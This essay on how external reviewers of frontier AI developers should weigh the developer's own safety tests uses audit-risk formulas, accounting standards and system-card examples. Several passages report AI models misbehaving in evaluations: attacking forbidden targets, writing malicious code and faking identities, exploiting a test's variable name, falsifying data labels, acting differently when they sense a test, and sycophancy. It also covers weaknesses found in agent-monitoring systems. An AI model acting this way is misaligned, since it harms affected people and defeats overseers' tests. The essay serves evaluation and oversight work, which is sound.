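Uncertainty about the developer's bias increases the expected loss from deferring. Suppose the loss is the square of the bias, and the bias is equally likely to be 0 or 20 points. The average bias is 10, but the average loss is 200 (half of 0² plus half of 20²), twice the loss from a bias the reviewer knows to be 10. Adding 10 points to whatever the developer proposes would reduce the average loss to 100, but only if the developer doesn't anticipate the adjustment.

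A developer that does anticipate this will ask for 10 points less. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Wouter Dessein, 2002) compares handing a decision to an agent with keeping it and asking the agent for advice that nobody can check. It builds on an earlier result by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel that such advice gets vaguer as the two sides' interests diverge.

Suppose the reviewer thinks any share from 24% to 76% is equally likely to be right, which again gives a standard deviation of 15 points. If both sides know that the developer's bias is 10 points, the developer can credibly communicate only whether the right share is above about 70%. The reviewer can believe a claim that it is, because if the claim were false, the developer would have to pay for far more testing than it wants. Following this crude advice gives a mean squared error of about 156, which is better than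 ignoring the developer but worse than deferring to it. With a bias of 20 points, even this crude advice isn't credible.

Dessein concluded that a principal often does better to delegate a decision than to keep it and listen to the agent's advice, provided the agent's bias is not too large compared with the principal's uncertainty. This supports deferring to the developer, but it assumes that the auditor cannot check what the developer says. An auditor with access to incident logs and abandoned tests can check much of it.

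The argument also depends on the reviewer knowing how large the bias is. A developer that wants to seem unbiased can readily agree to tests that take little time or money and resist only the more demanding ones, so a reviewer who judges it by its general helpfulness will underestimate the bias. Better evidence is whether the developer has given something up for the sake of testing, for example by delaying a launch to run a test that nobody required.

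A reviewer can also defer within limits, an arrangement that Holmström studied. For a developer that always wants to spend less, the useful limit is a minimum, and the developer can choose any share above it. Under the same assumptions, the best minimum is about 34% of the budget if the bias is 10 points and 44% if it is 20. The table gives the average loss from each approach in squared percentage points.

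| What the reviewer does | Developer's bias is 10 points | Developer's bias is 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| Defers completely | 100 | 400 |
| Imposes its own estimate | 225 | 225 |
| Asks for advice it cannot check, then decides | 156 | 225 |
| Sets a minimum and lets the developer choose above it | 74 | 195 |

The minimum does best in both columns, because it stops the developer from neglecting the risk and still lets it spend more when it knows the risk is large. The four named risks in Europe's Code of Practice work somewhat like such a minimum.

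Quadratic loss penalizes overspending and underspending equally. For a risk that could kill thousands of people, too little testing is surely worse, so a reviewer should set the minimum higher than this calculation gives. The model also fits poorly when the developer has left a risk off its list, because the harm then comes from having no test rather than from a slightly small budget.

### How financial auditors use a company's own work

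External auditors of company accounts regularly decide whether to use tests the company's own staff have run. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of public companies. Its standard *AS 2201* covers audits of a company's internal controls over financial reporting, such as the checks that should stop an employee from recording a false sale. Under this standard, an auditor may use work by the company's internal auditors, other employees, or outsiders working under management's direction.

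Before relying on the developer's work, the auditor has to assess the competence and objectivity of the people who did it. Competence means having the knowledge to do the task well, and objectivity means being able to do it impartially and with intellectual honesty. The more competent and objective these people are, the more of their work the auditor may use. But the auditor should not use work by people who are low in either quality, even if they are high in the other.

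This rule is stricter than the delegation model, in which enough expertise can outweigh any bias. It makes sense when an auditor cannot tell how large the bias is. A skilled tester who wants a particular result is also better at getting it without leaving traces.

The amount of reliance also depends on what could go wrong. As the risk associated with a control rises, the auditor has to do more of the testing itself. A reviewer might accept an AI developer's own scores on a minor problem but rerun its biological weapons tests, even if the same capable team ran both.

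A separate standard, AS 2605, covers internal auditors. According to the IIA, their professional body, the external auditor should judge their competence and objectivity in light of how their work will affect the audit. An external auditor that only wants background information can therefore ask for less evidence of both than one that plans to skip its own tests. AS 2605 allows the external auditor to rely on the company's results, but always requires it to make its own judgements about risk, including which risks matter, and about whether the testing was sufficient.

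Under ISA 610, the international standard, external auditors similarly consider whether internal auditors are competent and objective, and also whether they work in a systematic and disciplined way with quality control. When the board that writes the international standards proposed revising ISA 610 (IAASB, 2010), it had heard complaints from some people that external auditors made too little use of what internal auditors knew, and from others that they relied on it too much.

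In a 2026 letter to the PCAOB, the IIA proposed modernising the American rules and stressed that "reliance is not delegation", because the external auditor alone remains responsible for its report. The IIA has an interest in the outcome, since it represents the people whose work external auditors would use, but the distinction is sound. An AI evaluator that adopts a developer's results should likewise be ready to defend them as its own evidence.

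Auditors don't always follow these rules. IIA Netherlands' *The PCAOB monitors compliance with Auditing Standard No. 5* describes inspections under an earlier version of AS 2201. In numerous instances, auditors had used more of other people's work than the risk justified, including on controls over journal entries, where managers can override the normal process to commit fraud. Some auditors had done little or nothing to check the competence of the people they relied on, or had not properly assessed their objectivity. These auditors were trained professionals who had a detailed standard and faced inspection, both of which AI evaluators usually lack.

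A reviewer should ask who ran each of the AI developer's evaluations, whom they report to, and what they stand to gain from a launch. The reviewer could reasonably use results from a specialist team that reports to the board, after repeating a sample of the tests. If the product team ran the same tests in the week before release, the reviewer should run them again.

Few developers seem to have the kind of internal auditors that AS 2605 describes. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, found that outside assurance at these companies mostly covers narrow technical claims. They saw little evidence that it covers governance or whether a company follows its own safety framework. They recommend considering internal auditors who report directly to the board, though they acknowledge that an in-house team raises more doubts about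 independence than an outside firm does.

The age of the evidence also matters. Gomez and colleagues judge that assurance about a model's behaviour goes out of date fastest, because people keep finding new ways around safeguards, while assurance about governance lasts longest. They cite an estimate that major models appear roughly every 110 days. A reviewer can probably still use last year's finding about who has the authority to stop a release, after checking for changes, but shouldn't use last year's test of how often the model refuses dangerous requests.

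### Effective challenge

American bank regulators have a test for whether an internal review deserves trust. Banks use statistical models to decide whom to lend to and to estimate how much they might lose. From 2011, the regulators' guidance called for "effective challenge" of these models, meaning critical analysis by people who can find a model's weaknesses and get them fixed. Whether a challenge was effective depended on the challengers' incentives, competence and influence, according to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

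The regulators replaced that guidance in April 2026 but kept the idea. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) calls for people with the right expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the "organizational standing and influence" to bring about change. Independence has replaced incentives in this list, but the document still mentions incentives elsewhere, as a possible conflict of interest between the people who build models and those who validate them.

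The new guidance states that it sets no enforceable standards. A bank that ignores it won't face criticism from its supervisor for that alone, although regulators can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. An external reviewer can borrow the idea of effective challenge for an AI developer but can't cite this guidance as a rule that covers the developer's models.

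Testers' influence over management is the most useful addition to the accountants' tests, because competent and objective testers achieve little if management ignores them. The expert testers who had doubts about OpenAI's sycophantic update were evidently competent enough to notice a problem, but they couldn't stop the launch.

A reviewer can ask a developer's internal testers to describe the last time they wanted a test that management didn't want to run, and what happened next. If the testers can't think of a case, their managers may be unusually willing to run the tests they ask for, or the testers may have stopped asking. If the reviewer can't tell which explanation is right, they should treat the company's internal review as weaker evidence.

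The bank guidance also allows for cases where a bank urgently needs a model before anyone has finished validating it. It suggests limiting the model's use, monitoring it more closely and telling the people affected about its limitations. A developer that skips a test because of a launch date could likewise release the model to fewer users until it has the result.

### The audit risk formula

Financial auditors have a formula for converting their trust in a company's controls into an amount of testing. In the PCAOB's *AS 1101*, audit risk is the risk that an auditor gives an inappropriate opinion on accounts that contain a material misstatement, meaning an error or fraud large enough to matter. The standard divides this into parts and requires more evidence from the auditor's own tests when the company's accounts are more likely to be wrong. It gives no equation, but accountants commonly write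 one:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Each term has a fairly natural counterpart in AI testing:

- inherent risk is the chance that a misstatement would occur if the company had no controls; for AI, it is the chance that a model would have a particular serious failure before the developer looked for it;
- control risk is the chance that the company's controls fail to prevent or catch the misstatement in time; for AI, it is the chance that the developer's tests and safeguards fail to catch and fix the failure;
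- detection risk is the chance that the external reviewer's own tests also miss it.

Multiplying the risks makes sense because all three things have to go wrong together. An archived PCAOB standard describes audit risk in terms of these events happening together. *Enhanced Auditor Guidance for Identifying and Assessing the Risk of Material Misstatement*, from TXCPA, a society of Texas accountants, treats the risk of a misstatement as inherent risk multiplied by control risk.

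Suppose a reviewer wants an audit risk of no more than 5% and thinks there is an 80% chance that a new model would have some serious failure without the developer's testing. If the developer's work catches half of such failures, control risk is 0.5, and the permitted detection risk (the chance that the reviewer's tests miss the failure) is 0.05 ÷ (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.125. If the reviewer gives the developer's work no credit, control risk is 1, and the permitted detection risk falls to 0.05 ÷ 0.8 = 0.0625.

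The reviewer can turn these figures into a number of tests. If the failure would show up in 1% of independent trials, the chance of seeing none in *n* trials is 0.99^*n*. That chance falls below 0.125 after 207 trials and below 0.0625 after 276. All of the trials must be free of the failure, because a single one would show that it occurs.

Relying on the developer has therefore saved the reviewer 69 of the 276 trials, a quarter of the work. The saving is worthwhile if each trial takes a biologist an afternoon, but if each is an automated prompt that costs a few cents, the reviewer might as well ignore the developer's results and run them all.

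### When nobody tests the risk

A reviewer can rely on the developer too much. Suppose the reviewer assumes that the developer's tests catch half of all serious failures and runs its 207 trials, but the developer's tests would have caught none. The true audit risk is then 0.8 × 1 × 0.125 = 10%, twice the target.

If the reviewer instead accepts the developer's decision not to test for the failure, neither of them runs a trial. Unless a general safeguard prevents the failure, control risk and detection risk are both 1, and the full inherent risk of 80% remains. The table shows how much worse this is, and also includes a case in which the reviewer trusts the developer to catch 90% of failures.

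| What the reviewer assumes or does | Failure-free trials needed | Audit risk if the developer's work would catch nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the developer's work no credit | 276 | 5% |
| Assumes the developer catches half of failures | 207 | 10% |
| Assumes the developer catches 90% of failures | 47 | 50% |
| Accepts the developer's decision not to test | 0 | 80% |

Deferring to the developer on what to test is riskier than relying on its test results, though very heavy reliance on those results can be nearly as risky. An auditor that relies on the developer's results still runs some trials of its own, which limit the damage if its trust is misplaced. It has no such protection when it accepts the developer's decision to leave a risk untested.

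More testing of the listed risks doesn't help find the missing ones either. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, on audit sampling, warns that an auditor cannot find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. Customers may confirm every debt in a company's books, for example, without revealing a debt that the company never recorded. To find unrecorded sales, an auditor has to start from another source, such as shipping documents. A reviewer looking for untested risks similarly has to look outside the developer's test results.

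A developer can still have a good reason for leaving out a risk. If the inherent risk is 2%, it is already below the 5% target before anyone runs a test. For the same reason, AS 2201 does not require an auditor to test a control whose failure couldn't plausibly lead to a material misstatement. But the developer's decision then depends on the claim that the inherent risk is low, so the reviewer should ask for evidence of that. The target should also be lower for worse harms, since few people would accept a 2% chance that a model gives a novice real help in making a biological weapon.

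### Why these numbers are only illustrative

Nobody has good data for estimating the inherent and control risks of a new AI model. Accountants find inherent risk hard to quantify even for ordinary company accounts, and sometimes set it at 1 to be cautious. AI auditors also lack universally accepted standards (Farley and Lansang, *AI Auditing*, 2025), so two reviewers might disagree about what counts as a failure. A reviewer therefore can't justify reporting an audit risk of exactly 5%.

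The number of trials needed depends heavily on how rare the failure is. If it appears in one trial in a thousand instead of one in a hundred, the reviewer needs about 2,079 failure-free trials instead of 207. A chatbot that holds millions of conversations a day would still produce the rarer failure thousands of times a day.

The calculation also assumes independent trials, but AI evaluators often test many versions of a similar prompt. Suppose the 207 trials are 23 prompts, each worded in nine ways, and the model always passes or fails all nine versions together. The reviewer has then run only 23 independent trials. It would have a 79% chance of missing a failure with a 1% rate, instead of 12.5%, and its audit risk would be about 32%. A model that recognises tests and behaves well during them is a worse problem, because extra trials may never reveal the failure.

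Multiplying the risks is misleading if the reviewer and developer share a blind spot. A reviewer that reruns the developer's questions will probably miss whatever those questions missed. In the extreme case, its detection risk is 1 for every failure that got past the developer, so the audit risk is 0.8 × 0.5 × 1 = 40%, however many times it repeats the test. Repeating the developer's tests is a good way to catch false reporting, but it will rarely catch bad test design. The reviewer has to write some of its own questions to reduce the risk as much as the formula implies.

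An audit risk of 5% means that 5% of all the models reviewed have the failure and still pass. The failure rate among the models that pass can be higher. In the example where the developer catches and fixes half of all failures, about 8% of the models that pass would still have one. Where the developer catches none, the figure is 20%, because the reviewer rejects most models and the bad ones that get through are a larger share of the few that pass. To reduce that 20% to 5%, the reviewer would need 431 failure-free trials rather than 276. A company's customers see only the models that passed, so they would probably care more about the failure rate among those models than about the audit risk.

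## Checking the developer's list of risks for gaps

Because repeating the developer's tests won't reveal a risk that the developer left out, an external reviewer has to search for missing risks separately. The search has five steps:

1. Ask for every risk the developer considered, including those it rejected, with its reasons.
2. Write an independent list of risks before reading the developer's.
3. Compare the two lists.
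4. Grade each omission by the severity of the harm, its likelihood and the quality of the developer's reason.
5. Keep part of the test budget for risks that the reviewer chooses, including a few at random.

The request comes first because the developer may need weeks to answer it, and the reviewer can write its own list in the meantime.

### What to ask the developer for

The best source for this check is the developer's risk register. If the developer doesn't have one, the reviewer can compile a list from minutes of the company's safety group, incident reports, user complaints, and records of tests that managers declined after staff proposed them or that the company has retired. The reviewer should also note when staff recorded each reason for leaving out a risk, because a reason written at the time of the decision is better evidence than one written for the reviewer.

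Retired tests are easy to overlook. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains why the company retired a test that asked models to pick which of five designed proteins would bind to a target. Staff who read the transcripts found that some earlier versions of the model had worked out how many correct answers to expect, because a variable name in the test contained "single_true". OpenAI introduced new tests of biological design that use unpublished laboratory data. A reviewer can check both the fault and the replacements. If a developer retires a test without replacing it, the reviewer should treat the risk as missing from its list.

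### Writing the second list first

People are bad at noticing what a list leaves out. In a 1978 experiment, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start and asked how often each would be the cause. Some people saw a version that left out several major causes. They should have attributed those failures to "all other problems", but they raised that category's share far less than they needed to. Experienced mechanics made much the same mistake. A reviewer who reads the developer's list first will probably overestimate how complete it is.

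One good starting point for an independent list comes from Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, who want audits to cover four categories of risk:

- intentional misuse, such as cyberattacks;
- unintended behaviour, such as errors that harm the user or a model that pursues the wrong goal;
- information security, such as theft of a model or of user data;
- emergent social phenomena, such as addiction to AI or help with self-harm.

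The last category is probably the most useful for finding gaps. A framework that covers only sudden disasters with thousands of victims, as OpenAI's largely does, will tend to leave out harms that build up slowly across many conversations.

The categories are too broad to test directly, so the reviewer has to list specific risks under each one. These can come from past incidents, the systemic risks named in Europe's code, and published risk taxonomies. Ziosi and colleagues note that such taxonomies are growing in number and that some cover a single setting, such as chatbots, mental health or deepfakes. The reviewer should consider internal use as well as public release. Brundage and colleagues point out that a model can cause harm even if the company never offers it to customers.

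Competitors' documents can also help auditors find gaps, because companies sort the same risks differently. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 lists three areas the company assessed under its safety framework: chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, and high-stakes misalignment (serious cases of a model acting against its makers' intentions). OpenAI's framework lists cyberattacks instead of misalignment.

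A reviewer who compared the two companies' lists would find misalignment missing from OpenAI's and cyberattacks missing from Anthropic's, but each company deals with the missing risk elsewhere. OpenAI now requires a model to pass alignment tests before internal use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes safeguards that stop Fable from doing certain high-risk tasks in biology and cybersecurity. The reviewer should still ask what happens after a bad result, since a risk outside the main framework may have no threshold that triggers action.

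Anthropic's system cards also include items for the social category. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports evaluations of user wellbeing alongside tests of honesty and of the model's safety when it acts as an agent.

### Comparing the lists for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI published two documents when it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. One of them, *Safety overview* (2026), makes seven points, mostly about cyberattacks, resistance to misuse, alignment and monitoring. It mentions external testing but doesn't name any outside evaluator.

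The system card is much longer and names five organisations that tested the model. SecureBio tested biological abilities, and Irregular, a security lab, tested cyberattacks. Gray Swan tested prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material the model will read. Apollo Research looked for strategic deception, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, examined several kinds of misaligned behaviour. Four unnamed red-teaming firms looked for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals.

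The table sorts the tests in OpenAI's card into the four categories from Brundage and colleagues. The last column lists risks with no dedicated test reported in the card's main sections.

| Category | What OpenAI tested | What outsiders tested | No dedicated test reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional misuse | Biological design and laboratory troubleshooting; finding and exploiting software flaws; jailbreaks | Biology (SecureBio); cyberattacks (Irregular); jailbreaks (four firms) | Persuasion; nuclear weapons |
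| Unintended behaviour | Obeying restrictions; deception; factual errors; unwanted actions in workplace software | Out-of-scope attacks and sabotage of safety research (AISI); strategic deception (Apollo) | Sycophancy; bias; contact between agents working for the same user |
| Information security | Prompt injection; attacks on software similar to OpenAI's own | Prompt injection (Gray Swan) | How well OpenAI protects the model from theft |
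| Emergent social phenomena | Emotional reliance; conversations about self-harm; limits for users under 18 | None | Effects on real users over time |

The outside tests mostly follow OpenAI's priorities. Nine organisations tested Astra, but the card doesn't report that any of them studied emotional reliance or another social effect. Inviting more evaluators won't fill a gap if they all specialise in risks the developer already tests.

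Comparing a developer's successive system cards is an easy way to find possible gaps in its testing. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI committed to adding sycophancy tests to its release process. Its system card for GPT-5, published in August 2025, had sections on sycophancy, bias and performance in different languages. The Astra card has no section on any of them. OpenAI may have dropped the tests or merely stopped publishing the results, and a reviewer would need the internal list to find out.

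Developers sometimes point out gaps themselves. OpenAI acknowledges that none of its measurements capture how readily its agents contact other agents working for the same user, although staff had noticed this behaviour in internal testing. The company is still developing tests for communication between agents, but a reviewer could reasonably have asked for at least a rough test of this behaviour before the release.

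### When a tested risk still has a gap

The developer's tests may not cover a risk well even if it appears on both lists. To test whether Astra would attack systems outside its assignment, OpenAI gave it extremely difficult hacking problems and planted an easier, forbidden target nearby. At the highest reasoning setting, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never attacked it.

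AISI designed a different test, based on recent cases in which models had attacked real open-source projects. It gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to be on by accident. Astra went outside the intended scope in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. Among other things, it wrote malicious code for a simulated software project and created fake identities to deceive the project's developers. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra went out of scope in only 2 of 500 runs.

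AISI's result may overstate the danger, because Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated. AISI was still studying how much this affected Astra's actions. OpenAI had also cautioned that its test covered only two planted services. Still, a reviewer who saw OpenAI's test and marked "attacks outside the assignment" as covered would have missed the behaviour AISI found. An independent list should therefore include the different ways each risk might arise.

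The reviewer should also record how thorough each test was. Apollo found that Astra falsified data labels in only 17 of 10,000 runs of one simulated task. But Apollo had three days to test, and Astra showed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one of its higher reasoning settings, so Apollo doesn't regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence either way. AISI also warned that it had tested only a small range of undesired behaviours, and it couldn't complete its planned tests of how well monitors can follow Astra when it acts as an agent.

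### Estimating what both lists missed

The overlap between two lists gives a rough estimate of how many risks are on neither. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. They mark some, release them, and see what share of a second catch has marks.

Suppose the developer lists 30 risks, the reviewer independently lists 24, and 18 appear on both. The developer found 18 of the reviewer's 24 risks, or 75%. If it also found 75% of all the risks that matter, the total is 30 ÷ 0.75 = 40. The two lists together contain 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different risks, so about four are missing from both.

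This is probably an underestimate, because the method assumes that the two parties worked independently and that every risk was equally easy to find. Both have read the same papers, and some risks, such as biological weapons, are obvious to everyone. The result also depends on how finely each party divides its risks, so they need to agree on that before counting. The estimate is most useful as a warning. If the lists overlap very little, both are probably far from complete, and the reviewer should spend some time exploring the model without a list.

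### Grading the omissions

Many companies score a risk's severity and likelihood from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. This works badly for rare catastrophes, because a risk with severity 5 and likelihood 1 gets the same score as one with severity 1 and likelihood 5. A small chance of mass death then ranks level with a frequent nuisance. It is safer to sort omitted risks by severity first, then by likelihood among those of similar severity.

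What the reviewer does next depends on how good the developer's reason is for leaving out a risk. The best reason is evidence that the risk is low. A claim that another test or safeguard covers the risk is also good if it proves correct. A lack of time or money may be a fair reason to postpone a test, but it doesn't show how dangerous the model is. If nobody considered the risk, the developer had no reason for omitting it. Courts found the same fault in the decision to drop airbags without discussing them.

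Developers often skip a test because a stronger model has already passed a similar one. OpenAI didn't test GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model in the same family as Astra, against its highest biological threshold because Luna had scored below an earlier model on every test for the next threshold down. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 similarly compares the model with the more capable Claude Fable 5, which the company had judged to pose very low alignment risk. But it also reports that Opus 5 showed no new concerning alignment properties.

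This is a good reason to skip a test of ability but a much weaker reason to skip a test of behaviour, because a less capable model can behave worse. OpenAI tested whether its models would follow improper instructions on a simulated message board, such as instructions to disclose private information. Astra never did, but GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper alternative, carried out the forbidden action in 11% of the runs in which it found the board.

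Other reasons hold only under certain conditions. OpenAI doesn't apply its new misalignment monitoring to Astra in one of its programming interfaces, because the model can't reason and use tools there at the same time. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI says it has no current plans to offer Astra with reasoning switched off. Together, these statements suggest Astra can't use tools through that interface at all, which would be a good reason not to monitor it for harmful tool use there. But that reason would no longer hold if OpenAI changed the setting, so the reviewer should record the condition with the grade.

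### Sycophancy: a risk that grew

In its later account of the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, OpenAI said that people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it hadn't seen as much a year earlier. The update also added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thought might have weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

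These facts help explain the gap, but they were also reasons to close it. Personal advice made the possible harm more severe, since encouraging a rash decision does more damage than praising a mediocre poem. Training on users' approval made sycophancy more likely, because people tend to like agreement. A reviewer who graded the risk low in early 2024 should have raised the grade by April 2025.

This is easy to see in hindsight, but a reviewer at the time would have had dozens of other possible problems to consider. A practical rule is to grade the omissions again whenever the developer changes what it rewards in training or people start using the model for something new. Outsiders can learn about new uses from the public, but only the developer can tell them about a change in what training rewards.

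### Persuasion: a risk that OpenAI removed

OpenAI's 2023 framework tracked persuasion, and in 2024 the company rated GPT-4o a medium risk in that category, higher than in any other it tracked. OpenAI removed the category in 2025, saying that persuasion didn't fit its new criteria. It didn't claim that its models had proved less persuasive than it had thought.

Later evidence suggests that AI's ability to persuade is considerable. In the June 2026 preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues, from AISI and the University of Oxford, reported that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters. It was also almost three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

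This evidence bears on some of OpenAI's criteria more than others. It shows that researchers can measure persuasion, at least in experiments, and gives some support to the idea that AI adds something new, although a wealthy campaign could already hire many canvassers. But it doesn't show that persuasion could do harm on the scale OpenAI's framework requires, or that the harm would be sudden or irreparable. OpenAI could therefore accept the study's findings and still exclude persuasion under its own criteria.

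A reviewer doesn't have to adopt those rules. Someone who cares about elections or fraud could reasonably consider persuasion important even if it never causes a sudden disaster. But because OpenAI has given a reason and named other safeguards, the reviewer should first ask whether those safeguards work. It could ask how many manipulation campaigns OpenAI's monitoring for misuse has caught, and request the assessment of harmful manipulation that OpenAI needs for Europe's code.

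A reviewer might grade some of the omissions for the GPT-6 family as follows. The grades are illustrative, and internal documents could change any of them.

| Omission | Developer's reason | Severity | Likelihood | Quality of reason | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Doesn't fit the criteria; other safeguards apply | Disputed | High | Fair | Ask for evidence that the safeguards work |
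| Sycophancy | None in the card | Medium; high for vulnerable users | Medium | None | Ask for unpublished results, and test if there are none |
| Contact between agents of the same user | Tests still in development | Medium to high | High, since staff have seen it | Fair | Run a rough test now |
| Outside test of protection against theft | None in the card | High | Unknown | None | Ask for existing security audits |
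| Luna at the highest biological threshold | Weaker than an earlier model | High | Low | Good | Accept, after checking the scores |

### Gaps across the industry

GPT-4o and Astra are both OpenAI models, so they are weak evidence about developers in general. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh et al., 2025) covers many more companies. It compares more than 180 reports that developers published with their models against a similar number of evaluations that appeared after release, and it also draws on interviews with developers. It focuses on social impacts such as bias, privacy, environmental effects and the treatment of workers.

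Developers' own reporting on these subjects was sparse and often superficial, and it had declined over time for bias and environmental impact. Outside evaluators covered bias, harmful content and differences in performance between groups more thoroughly, but they can't reliably determine where a company got its training data or what it pays its content moderators. In the interviews, developers said they often gave such disclosures low priority unless the disclosures helped sell the product or the law required them.

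The study measures what companies report, so companies may have tested for some of the missing risks without publishing the results. Its findings are consistent with the Astra card, which has no section on bias. They also suggest that outsiders cover more of the social risks when they can choose their own subjects, as researchers who publish after release usually can. A reviewer looking for gaps before release should therefore read what independent researchers found in the previous model.

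### Keeping part of the budget in reserve

The reviewer should spend most of its reserve on the omissions with the worst grades. Brundage and colleagues support this kind of freedom. They want auditors to define their own metrics and adjust the scope as issues emerge, rather than only validate methods the company has already chosen.

A small part of the testing should go to omitted risks with low grades, which the reviewer picks at random. Suppose there are ten such risks and the reviewer picks two. If three of the ten are serious, the chance of picking at least one of them is 1 − (7/10 × 6/9), or about 53%. If only one is serious, the chance is 20%. These figures are upper limits on the chance of finding a serious problem, because the test could still miss it.

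Those odds are modest, and inspectors in Gujarat found more extreme polluters when they chose where to go, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on chance. But random tests have two advantages over targeted ones. The developer can't predict them, so it has some reason to check every risk on the list. They also test the reviewer's judgement, because if randomly chosen "minor" risks keep turning out to be serious, the reviewer is grading badly.

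With 100 days of testing, for example, a reviewer might spend 75 on the risks that both lists rank highly, 20 on the worst omissions and five on risks drawn at random. The best split depends on how well the reviewer knows the developer. A first review needs more days for omissions and random draws, because nobody yet knows how good the developer's list is.

### Whose interests the second list reflects

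A developer could object that outsiders have interests too. An organisation that specialises in biological risk will probably rank biology highly, and it may win more work if others agree. *Frontier AI Auditing* was written partly by staff of METR and Apollo, which evaluate models, and of UL Solutions, a product-testing company. Several contributors work for organisations that could benefit if developers bought more audits. This doesn't make the paper's four categories wrong, but a developer is entitled to ask why a risk is on the list and who would be paid to test for it.

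Outsiders may also favour risks that are easy to measure. A hacking test has a clear result, because the model either retrieves a hidden piece of text or doesn't. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a chatbot slowly weakens someone's friendships. An evaluator with five days to produce a result will prefer the hacking test. OpenAI's measurability criterion has the same weakness, so the developer's list and the outsider's may well neglect the same risks.

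Using several reviewers with different expertise should reduce these problems. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors who lack the necessary range of skills subcontract some of the work or form consortia. If one reviewer exaggerates biological risk and another exaggerates the risk of deception, each can challenge the other's ranking. Reviewers should write their lists separately before they meet, because otherwise the first person to speak may influence what the others list.

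Using several reviewers to check for gaps works only if their biases differ. Nine outside organisations tested Astra without reporting on its social effects, so having many reviewers isn't enough. At least one has to know about the neglected category, which here might mean a clinical psychologist or a researcher who studies how people form attachments to chatbots. A tenth organisation that tests for jailbreaks would help much less.

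Including reviewers with varied expertise does less to correct the preference for measurable risks, because specialists in every field like a clear result. Grading the severity of each omitted risk before anyone discusses how to test for it helps to counter this preference. If a serious risk has no good test, the reviewer can look for other evidence, such as user complaints or interviews with the developer's support staff, and report what remains unknown as a scope limitation.

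## Agreeing the scope with the developer

An external reviewer that finds a risk missing from a developer's list usually can't test for it without the developer's help, and the reviewer's contract sets out what help it can expect. Even a reviewer that is free to choose its own questions can end up following the developer's priorities, because it can answer only the questions its access allows.

Evaluators have published some of the terms of their embedded assessments in 2026, so outsiders can now see how this works in practice.

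### METR's three weeks at Anthropic

Charnock and colleagues count METR's work at Anthropic in March 2026 as the first embedded assessment of a leading AI developer's internal systems. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses.

METR's exercise is good evidence that an outsider can find things insiders have missed, even on a short visit. It is much weaker evidence about the rest of Anthropic's safety work, because METR examined only part of the monitoring. It also couldn't show whether Anthropic tests its models for the right risks, because the exercise didn't cover that subject.

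METR and Redwood Research tried a similar arrangement at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Each sent one researcher, who had an escort on site and used a device that never left the premises. OpenAI gave them access to internal code, documents and some technical staff.

METR and Redwood had deep access but much less freedom to publish. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary, and the two evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

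### What "employee-like" access would mean

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators on an ongoing basis. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised evaluators "employee-like access". Charnock and colleagues report that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also expressed general support.

The phrase leaves open which employee the evaluator should resemble, since most people at a large company can't read its training code. Charnock and colleagues propose matching the access of staff who carry out similar risk assessments, or of senior alignment researchers. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the group behind the AEF-1 standard, sets a similar level. More than 100 people signed it in a personal capacity. It asks for at least five things:

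- independence: no AI company owns or governs the evaluator, does other significant business with it, or makes payment depend on its findings;
- variety: companies host several evaluators with different expertise and let them report their disagreements;
- openness: evaluators disclose their methods, findings and terms, can speak directly to the company's board, and face only narrow, time-limited redactions;
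- protection: companies don't retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators can count on funding even after reporting them;
- access: evaluators see what senior employees doing comparable work see, except for sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

The letter protects an evaluator's choice of methods more clearly than its choice of which risks to test. It asks companies to cover "a range of priority risk areas" but doesn't specify who sets the priorities. A company could arguably meet all five conditions while limiting every evaluator to risks the company already tests.

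Some signatories have an interest in the outcome, including the chief executive of Transluce and a member of METR's staff, whose organisations have since signed agreements with OpenAI. Others, such as the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, have no such obvious stake.

Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation GovAI, come closer to settling who chooses what to assess. They want every embedded assessment to cover at least three areas: how the company monitors its internal agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether its models are aligned. They also want the evaluator to receive any further information it requests unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse, which the developer should share.

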